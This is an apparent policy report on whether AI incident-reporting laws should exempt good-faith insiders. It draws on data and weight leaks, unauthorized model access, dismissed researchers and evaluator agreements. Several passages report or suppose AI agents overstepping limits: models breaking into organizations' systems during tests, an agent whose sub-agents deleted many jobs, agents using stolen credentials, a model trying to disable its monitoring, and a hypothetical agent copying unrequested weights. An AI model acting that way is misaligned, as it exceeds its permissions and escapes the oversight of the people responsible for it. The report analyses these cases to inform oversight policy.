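The private files the two companies described came from office computers and were not training data. But the exposure arose because AI teams often need to share files too large to email. Wiz recommended keeping public data sets in a separate storage account, so that a faulty link could expose only files that were already public.

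The key also let anyone change or delete files. An outsider could have replaced the models with altered versions that, because of their file format, could run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. These models' weights were public, but if a researcher made the same mistake with unreleased weights, outsiders could steal and sabotage them.

Microsoft finished investigating the possible impact on 16 August, 55 days after Wiz's report. A developer with a 72-hour deadline would therefore have to decide whether to report an exposure long before it knew the consequences.

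### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data.

The attackers planted malicious code in a version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have obtained hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. The Record reported that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions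 about this claim.

These accounts don't mention an insider error. Someone at Mercor, or an automatic process, presumably installed the poisoned version, but installing a new version of a common library is ordinary work. The breach was therefore an attack by outsiders, not an accidental exposure.

The Mercor breach is still a useful test of how to word an exemption. If the exemption depended only on the conduct of the employee through whom the attackers got in, Mercor might have qualified, even though the attackers may have taken people's personal details. Whoever installed the library was probably acting in good faith and within the job.

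The early reports did not establish how long the attackers had access or exactly what they copied. According to Wired, the attackers might have obtained information about how AI developers train their models, which may have been the developers' most sensitive loss. The developers could not have confirmed or ruled this out from their own logs alone, because the attackers had broken into Mercor's systems.

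### Weights that approved users passed on

Two well-known leaks of weights began with people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

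The link existed to let strangers copy LLaMA, so nobody needed to investigate whether they had. Meta sent takedown requests to websites but continued to offer researchers access, and acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. Meta doesn't appear to have publicly identified who leaked the weights. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

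The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. He said the file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mistral left the file online, and Mensch merely suggested that the uploader credit the company. (A watermark is a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it, but it doesn't help the developer get the copy back.)

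Mistral had authorized its customer to hold the model, and whoever first shared LLaMA had presumably obtained it through Meta's approval process. Neither leak would have been reportable under a reporting rule based only on whether the insider who accessed the weights had permission. The developers lost control only when the weights reached people they had not approved.

Mensch's description of the employee also shows why a law would need to define good faith. If good faith means acting for the developer's purposes, the employee lacked it, because Mistral had not asked anyone to put the file online. If it means only acting without malice, the employee may have had it, and the exemption would cover releasing a model publicly.

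Neither leak is known to have caused a catastrophe, and many outside researchers and hobbyists used LLaMA. But these models were much weaker than today's. Training the largest LLaMA model took roughly 5 × 10²³ computing operations, nearly 200 times fewer than the threshold in California's law.

### Strangers using Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, which it believed could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private Discord group that looked for information about unreleased models gained access the same day. No one has reported that they obtained the model's weights.

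One member of the group worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group guessed the model's online location, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data vendor.

Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond a vendor's systems. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access.

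Anthropic described a similar event in a report on the risks of its models, published on 14 August. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It said nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

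The dates and the route through a vendor suggest that both accounts might concern the same event. But Bloomberg's source described a group that guessed where the model was, while Anthropic described contractors who obtained a key. No one appears to have publicly confirmed that the accounts match.

The contractors in Anthropic's account were not making an honest mistake, and an exemption for in-scope access would not have covered them. Their requests also probably didn't trigger the clauses on weights in the US laws and bills, because sending requests to a model is different from accessing its weights. This gap in the definitions would have mattered more than an exemption.

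Anthropic's assurance about the weights is fairly credible because an API key normally lets its holder query a model but not access its weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it unlikely that the contractors had used the model for biological weapons, but worried that someone could still have collected its answers to train an imitation. Anthropic reviewed logs of the contractors' use of Mythos Preview and considered the risk low.

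Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) raised the separate concern that if a group of AI enthusiasts could get in, foreign intelligence agencies might have too. There is no public evidence that they did. But a report of the enthusiasts' access would have been useful to an authority even if everyone in the group was harmless, because it would have revealed a weakness others could exploit.

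### What "no evidence of access" means

After an exposure, a company may announce that it has no evidence that anyone copied the material. That can be true whether the company searched complete records or had no records to search.

Microsoft concluded that the open link posed no risk to customers, but its public report doesn't establish whether anyone besides Wiz had used it. According to Wiz, owners can track the use of such links in detail only if they turn on logging for each storage account, at extra cost. Otherwise they have summary figures, which the system keeps for up to 93 days by default. Neither company disclosed whether detailed logging was on for this account. If it was off, the summary figures would have covered only the last 93 of the about 1,069 days the link was open, or 9%.

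Suppose a company thinks there was a 10% chance that one stranger used such a link, and that the visit was equally likely to fall on any of the 1,069 days. If it can search only the last 93 days and finds nothing, the chance falls to 9.2%. If it has records for the whole period that would reveal 99% of visits, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.1%. The company could truthfully report "no evidence of access" in both cases, but only the second search gives it good reason to think that nobody got in.

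Logs can also be missing because a faulty setting disabled logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractor platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of anything they would have flagged, so an empty log from those eleven months would not have been evidence that users behaved well. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

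Anthropic could partly fill this gap because it had kept transcripts. It used a newer model to search them for harmful biological content, and The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is evidence against such misuse, although the search may have missed some harmful conversations.

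In another incident, Anthropic had no such record because it did not log an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this. If a reporting rule exempted honest mistakes, a developer in this position would have to either report the event or claim the exemption based on a belief it couldn't test.

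Good records are of little use if no one reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar to Anthropic, the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, Anthropic could have truthfully said it had no evidence of a break-in.

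To show that nobody copied exposed files, a developer would need logs that the people involved could not alter and that cover every route to the files for the whole period of exposure. For weights, records can also be enough if they show that too little data left the server to make up a working copy, even if the developer can't identify every visitor.

An accidental exposure can therefore turn out to be as harmless as a contained mistake. Suppose an engineer opens a test server to the internet for ten minutes, and complete network records show that no outsider connected. The developer could reasonably log this event without reporting it, but the justification would be the network records, not the engineer's good faith. If the records were missing, the developer should have to report the exposure.

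### Whether weights and training data need different rules

Weights are easier to protect because there are few files to guard. rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic applies to them. One restricts which cloud storage locations staff can use, which should make Microsoft's mistake harder to repeat with weights. Others let only approved programs run and make staff with special cloud permissions log in again every hour. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of its report, and it doesn't claim that the controls would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers.

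Many more people handle training data than weights. RAND's proposed limits would give at most 170 people special access to weights, while roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's feedback platforms. Those people couldn't necessarily see whole data sets, but their conversations and ratings were potential training data. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even people seeking to make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not cover the platforms as a source of risk.

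The losses differ too. Someone who steals a weights file has a working model, whereas someone who copies one vendor's data still has to train one. But exposing personal data can harm people immediately, so privacy laws may require the vendor or developer to notify them, regardless of what an AI law requires.

It is harder to prove that nobody copied training data than to prove that nobody copied weights, because data files can be too small to stand out in network records and the vendor may hold the only logs. This doesn't justify a stricter reporting rule for training data, because most stolen data sets are less dangerous than a stolen model. An authority that received a notice about every open link at every vendor would spend much of its time on privacy breaches and trade secrets.

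These differences support different rules on what developers must report, but not on good faith. For both weights and training data, an exemption could reasonably cover a contained mistake, but should end once outsiders could have reached the material, unless the developer can show that none did. If a dangerous model's weights are exposed, the developer should tell the authority even if it has found no sign of copying. For training data, a duty to report to an AI authority could be limited to data that would help someone build a dangerous model or weapon, or information that would help outsiders reach a model. The details that hackers took from Mercor probably belong in the second group, though their importance may have become clear only after the Discord group used them.

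A developer may not know at first which files were on an exposed server. Because a leaked model can't be recalled, it would be safer for developers to treat the incident as an exposure of weights until they can check, and to correct the report later if no weights were exposed.

If only developers had to report incidents, reports of training data breaches could also come too late, because a vendor such as Mercor may know about a breach before any of its customers do. Developers could require prompt notice in their contracts, or legislators could require vendors to give it. An exemption for the vendor's honest employees should not remove the vendor's duty to notify developers, since each developer needs to find out what the attackers learned about its systems.

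## Evaluators, contractors and disputes over authorization

In most of the cases so far, it was fairly clear what the developer had allowed the insider to do, and the doubt was about her motives or what outsiders had copied. But a developer and an insider can also disagree about what the developer permitted, and the disagreement often emerges only after the developer has accused her of exceeding it.

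### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. On 8 October they published an open letter disputing their dismissals.

The investigation followed a leak to the technology news site The Information, which claimed on 1 September that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

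Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, of being the leaker, and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. All three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's description of the offence changed slightly. In its first statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused the three of violating policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it mentioned only handling. It added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter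 described, but didn't explain what the breach was. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of "good-faith mistakes". The company therefore applies its own good-faith exemption when disciplining staff, and decided that the three did not qualify.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not identify any message. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that Greenblatt worked on the investigation as a METR contractor.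 Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Both sides may therefore agree that Korbak was supposed to talk to Greenblatt. The Signal messages about the investigation were in scope if scope means only the task, but not if it also includes the channel.

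Balesni's case is about what he shared. He had helped write a proposal that AI companies should not build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. The open letter also says he removed sensitive details before sharing materials, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even so, honest people could disagree about whether such a document is confidential. If a researcher urges the industry not to build a certain kind of model, a competitor might guess that his employer is considering one.

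Wang's case comes closest to what the exemption would cover. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it didn't, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody else what the message contained. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, she notified an executive.

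If Wang's account is complete, she resembles the billing employee in HHS's example, who opened a misdirected email and alerted the sender. She is more like the nurse who looked up the film star if she opened the mailbox repeatedly out of curiosity. A mail log could show how often she opened it, but not whether the last click was a mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

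### What remains unverified

Neither side has published the messages at issue, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Some of the evidence may no longer exist because of the disappearing-message setting. An investigator might reasonably see that setting as an attempt to hide something, but Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley consider it basic security practice.

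There is also no public proof that OpenAI was retaliating. The three had pressed the company on safety in the months before it dismissed them, which is a reason to investigate the timing but doesn't establish why OpenAI acted. Mowshowitz wrote that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's track record, but those outsiders hadn't seen the messages either.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 11 sets of questions on 29 October and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. An authority would need the same information to check whether an insider had stayed in scope. Members of Congress were still asking for it about four weeks after the dismissals, whereas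 several of the reporting laws would give a developer 72 hours to decide.

In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

As with the hidden recorder at OpenAI, none of the AI incident laws or bills would have required a report, but the same disagreement could arise over access to model weights. Suppose Wang had opened a folder of weights instead of an email, under a law that exempted good-faith access within scope. OpenAI's first statement, which accused her of breaking the rules on access, would have supported a report, but the spokeswoman's later remark would have supported an exemption.

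### What evaluators can do at each level of access

Outside evaluators are more likely than employees to face such disputes because they know less about a company's customs and depend more on what their agreement allows. In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. The examples of overreach below are invented.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | How she might exceed it in good faith |
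|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts, read the answers and see basic documentation | Her login also lists a newer model, and she tests that one too |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal calculations, retrain it on her own data and read more detailed documentation | She retrains it on a data set that removes more of its safety training than the agreed test required |
| White-box | Also inspect all the weights, the architecture and the training data, and read internal security documents | The test server is slow, so she copies the weights to a faster one that the developer hasn't approved |

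Besides the model, Hurel and colleagues list what each level includes for training and evaluation data, system settings, connected tools and computing hardware. An agreement could therefore give an evaluator full access to a model's past test results but only black-box access to the model itself. If it promised only "grey-box access", each side might interpret the term differently.

Their matrix compares the types of access with seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It is meant to help developers choose safeguards, not decide which events to report, but the same honest mistake matters more at some levels of access than at others. A black-box evaluator who queries the wrong model has obtained some answers, while a white-box evaluator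 who copies the wrong file may have created a second working model on a badly protected machine. Exempting both because they meant well would ignore this difference in risk.

Refusing deep access would avoid that risk but make evaluations worse. Research that Hurel and colleagues cite found that someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs may misjudge what caused its behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to give evaluators "sufficient access", but there is no agreed definition of "sufficient". An evaluator who believes she needs to see the model's internal calculations to do her job properly could honestly interpret her permission more broadly than the developer does.

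### What an agreement should settle

The best evidence of an evaluator's scope is an agreement that both sides signed before either had a reason to reinterpret it. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator six weeks to find out whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Their contract should answer at least these questions:

- What is the access for? If the purpose is to test cyberattack skills, she shouldn't use the same access to study how the company trains its models, even if the files are open to her.
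- Which systems may she use? The contract should name the models, data sets and machines. "Relevant systems" would leave her to decide whether an older version of the model is relevant.
- What may she keep? She will have notes, transcripts and perhaps extracts of data. If the contract doesn't require her to delete them, she may store them on a laptop for years to defend her findings.
- Whom may she tell? She might ask a colleague in her own organization to check a surprising result, without realizing that the developer had approved only her.
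- When does it end? If her login still works in the seventh week, she may use it to correct a figure in her report. Her purpose is legitimate, but her permission has expired.

The contract should also name the people who can widen her scope and require them to do so in writing. Otherwise, an engineer at the developer might tell her over lunch to look at another model. She would reasonably think she had permission, but the security team would find no record of it. If she later had a dispute with the company, the engineer might remember the conversation differently.

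A public example is the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce. From early December, Transluce staff are to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal tests for problems such as deception. They get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and work on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so there should be a record of how the scope changed. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

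These terms settle most of the questions in advance. Transluce's announcement doesn't cover what its staff must delete afterwards, though they should have less material to keep because they work on OpenAI's devices.

Contractors who label data are often in a weaker position. A developer may agree on the scope of access with a staffing company that employs thousands of people, while the worker may know only the instructions on her screen. If she opens a batch of conversations that the platform offered her, she can easily show that she meant no harm, but she can't show that the batch was within scope if she has never seen the contract. The developer could interpret the contract in her favour to avoid a report, or against her to blame the staffing company.

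### The promises to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. By late November both companies had begun letting evaluators in, but Anthropic had come much closer to fulfilling its pledge.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model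 architecture.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three access levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. At the lowest level, organizations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

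The first results show that access doesn't guarantee the evidence will be made public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in the areas CNA listed.

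OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the company had signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the four organizations may see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. This access is deep by past standards, but Transluce said its own was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the programme as a whole does not meet Altman's pledge.

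Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and talk only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the limits affected its conclusions.

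OpenAI's narrow terms suit incident reporting better. If an Apollo researcher opened a model that was not on the agreed list, an auditor could confirm this by checking the list. At Anthropic, where METR's staff have broad access to internal tools, an auditor might have to decide whether opening a file was relevant to assessing risk, and almost any file could be. But broad access makes evaluators more likely to find what a company has missed, so it would not be worth narrowing their access just to make an exemption easier to apply.

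Broad access also puts the employees who deal with evaluators at risk of overstepping. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except for categories such as model architectures. An engineer who had to mention a feature of an unreleased architecture to explain why a safety test failed would break that rule, even though she was trying to help and the evaluator only listened. After the OpenAI dismissals, Korbak called for companies to set clear rules on how staff can talk to auditors. Such rules would protect confidential information better than leaving each engineer to guess, and engineers could cite them if their employer later accused them of overstepping.

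### Insiders at cloud companies

Some insiders work for neither the developer nor an evaluator. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its own security standard because of the companies that host its models. Anthropic had promised in the standard to protect model weights against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. It keeps the weights in data centres run by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which also develop AI models. Habryka reasoned that well-placed people at these companies could reach the weights through the machines, so Anthropic's security could be no better than its hosts'.

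But the standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", a broad category covering anyone who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request it. Anthropic had promised to stop a rival's espionage team but not these insiders. Someone at a cloud company could be both, so the wording didn't settle the argument. Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026, so the dispute is about what it had promised earlier. The underlying weakness may remain, since Anthropic did not claim in its August risk report that its controls would stop sophisticated insiders.

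One reply to this dispute is that an attacker can cause a security incident even if the company's security standard doesn't commit it to withstanding that kind of attack. An incident report describes what happened, so if a technician at a cloud company copied the weights of a dangerous model, the authority would need to know, whether or not Anthropic had promised to stop him.

Legislators should therefore be careful about borrowing a company's definition of an insider. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its standard because they are especially hard to stop, whereas a reporting exemption would exclude insiders on the assumption that they are mostly harmless. Using the company's definition for the exemption would relax reporting for some of the most dangerous people with access. Requiring good faith as well would help only if the developer could judge the motives of someone else's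 employee, whose messages and personnel file it can't see.

Like data vendors such as Mercor, the cloud company would often be the first to know about access by its own staff, because it holds the records of who entered the building and who used the administrative accounts. The developer's contract would therefore have to require the cloud company to notify the developer of such access.

### Employees who gather evidence for a regulator

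An employee may deliberately open files outside her assignment because she thinks her employer is breaking the law. If good faith means acting for the developer's purposes, she may not be acting in good faith, even if she is acting in the public interest.

Good-faith insiders are needed because much of the evidence about incidents like the Hugging Face breach is in files that only insiders can open. Months before that breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

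California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

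If the employee sues, she has to show that her disclosure contributed to her punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters in cases like the OpenAI dismissals, where the employer and the employee give different reasons for the dismissal.

SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors. It is limited to employees in certain jobs, which may exclude an engineer who only maintains servers, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency. SB 53 doesn't list METR as a recipient of reports, so an employee who reported to an evaluator like METR instead of the attorney general might lose the act's protection. The act protects disclosing information but doesn't expressly permit an employee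 to search for it in files outside her assignment.

Federal trade secret law makes a similar distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover unlawful access to the material by unauthorized means. An employee could therefore be immune for disclosing a document and still have to defend how she got it.

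Critics of the FRONTIER Act object that the bill as introduced contains no whistleblower protection. An employee who used the bill's public reporting channel would have to rely on other laws if her employer dismissed her. This omission is more serious because the bill has no harm threshold, so her own access could be reportable.

Suppose an engineer suspects that her employer has concealed a theft of model weights. To check, she opens a weights folder outside her assignment and finds a gap in its access log. The employer notices and reports her access within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would require. The report may be accurate, but the authority first hears of her as a suspect, and the company can cite the report when it suspends her and takes her laptop. If she contacts the authority a week later, she may seem to be excusing her own misconduct.

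A company-defined exemption could also hurt her if the company applied it selectively. If two engineers open the same folder, the company could classify the access of the one it trusts as a good-faith mistake and report the one who has criticized it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or any other developer has used incident reports this way. But a promise like OpenAI's to forgive "good-faith mistakes" depends heavily on the employer's judgement if the employer alone decides who qualifies.

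A finding in the engineer's favour can be as convenient for the company as one against her, because the company could use the exemption to suppress what she found. It could announce that she had acted in good faith and within a generous reading of her assignment, so there was nothing to report. She would keep her job, but the authority wouldn't learn about the gap in the log.

An evaluator can face the same choice without the same legal protection. If an Apollo researcher noticed signs that a model outside the agreed list had tried to disable its monitoring, investigating further would exceed her access. She could raise the signs with OpenAI, but a general exemption for good-faith access wouldn't stop her from losing her contract, because it would only limit what the developer must report to the authority.

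### AI agents using an employee's credentials

Employees increasingly give AI agents their logins so the agents can search files, run experiments or repair code. An agent shouldn't count as a good-faith insider, because nobody can reliably establish its purpose or honesty. The person who started the agent may have acted in good faith, but the agent may not have done what she asked.

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to find out why a model is running slowly. The agent uses her login to read that model's settings and performance records. This is part of the task, so it is no more reportable than if she had read them herself. The agent then finds that her login also gives it access to a second model, and copies that model's weights to compare the two. Her permissions allowed the copying, but the task didn't require it and she never asked for it.

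If the developer considered only the engineer's intentions, it would treat the copying as an honest mistake. An authority might worry more about a model that widens its own access than about a careless engineer. Whoever set the task that led to the Hugging Face breach did not intend OpenAI's agents to use stolen credentials.

A developer should judge an agent's access by the task an employee gave it and by the permissions that both the employee and the agent had. If the agent goes beyond the task or those permissions, the developer should treat the access as unauthorized, even if the employee acted in good faith. Whether to report it can then depend on facts such as which weights the agent reached and whether a copy left the approved systems. If the agent took the employee's credentials without her permission, her good faith is irrelevant because she is a victim of the access.

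For this to work, an agent needs its own account, linked to the person responsible for it, so that the log shows which of them acted. The developer should also keep the agent's instructions, because they record the scope of its task more exactly than most work assignments given to people. An instruction such as "do whatever is necessary to fix this" would still leave the limits open to dispute.

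## Alternative reporting rules, tested on numbers and cases

Legislators have at least five possible rules to choose from, so they aren't limited to exempting every good-faith insider or exempting none. In all five, "access" means reading, copying, altering or moving model weights, or letting someone else do so.

- **Full reporting.** The developer reports every access outside the insider's task or permissions, whatever her motive and whether or not anything left its systems. It never has to report access within scope.
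- **Scope exemption.** The developer reports an insider's access unless it was both in good faith and in scope. Abuse of trust within scope is therefore reportable, as is everything out of scope.
- **Conditional exemption.** The developer may leave out everything that the scope exemption covers. It may also leave out an honest out-of-scope mistake if the insider kept nothing and passed nothing on, and the developer logged the event within 72 hours.
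- **Log and totals.** The developer logs all access, lets an auditor inspect the log, and sends the authority only totals every three months.
- **Harm threshold.** The developer reports access only if it led to a stated harm, such as death or injury.

California, New York and Illinois have chosen a harm threshold. The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes close to full reporting, if "unauthorized" covers everything out of scope, and HIPAA's workforce exception resembles the conditional exemption. The closest match to the log-and-totals option is in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the periodic reports that developers write about models they use internally. It recommends telling regulators about breaches of security rules "whether or not malicious intent was established", the number of staff flagged as possible risks,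 and roughly how many people have each kind of access. The guide treats these reports as an addition to incident reports, so using totals alone would go further than it proposes.

### One year at an invented developer

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose insiders access a developer's weights 25,000 times in a year, and 500 of those events (2%) are out of scope. Ten of the 500 (2%) are malicious and the other 490 are honest mistakes. A reviewer at the developer examines all 500. He misjudges two of the ten malicious events (20%) as honest mistakes, but never misjudges an honest mistake as malicious.

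Two of the rules each need a further assumption. For the conditional exemption, suppose that 49 of the honest mistakes (10%) fail one of the conditions, for instance because the developer logged them late. For the harm threshold, suppose that one of the malicious events leads to an injury and none of the honest mistakes does.

| Rule | Reports sent | Malicious events reported | Malicious events missed |
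|---|---|---|---|
| Full reporting | 500 | 10 | 0 |
| Scope exemption | 500 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional exemption | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| Log and totals | 4 sets of totals | None individually, though the totals count 8 as malicious | 10 individually, including 2 that the totals count as mistakes |
| Harm threshold | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Full reporting and the scope exemption give the same result because the exemption removes only access that full reporting never covered. The two rules would differ if insiders also abused access within scope. If there were five such cases and a colleague told the developer about one, the developer would have to report that case under the scope exemption and the conditional exemption, but not under full reporting. The developer couldn't report the other four under any rule while it didn't know about them.

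The conditional exemption cuts the number of reports by 89% but misses two malicious events. About one in seven of the remaining reports would describe a malicious event, compared with one in 50 under full reporting. If each report took an official two hours to assess, this developer's reports alone would take 1,000 hours a year under full reporting and 114 under the conditional exemption.

An authority that receives a report may still fail to recognize what it describes. Under full reporting, the two events the reviewer misjudged would be reported as honest mistakes, and an official who knows less than the reviewer might accept that description. The zeros in the table are therefore the best results full reporting could achieve.

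### When the reviewer is wrong more often

If the reviewer's error rate is *e*, the developer sends 49 + 10 × (1 − *e*) reports under the conditional exemption and misses 10 × *e* malicious events:

| Reviewer's error rate | Reports sent | Malicious events reported | Malicious events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 51 | 2 | 8 |

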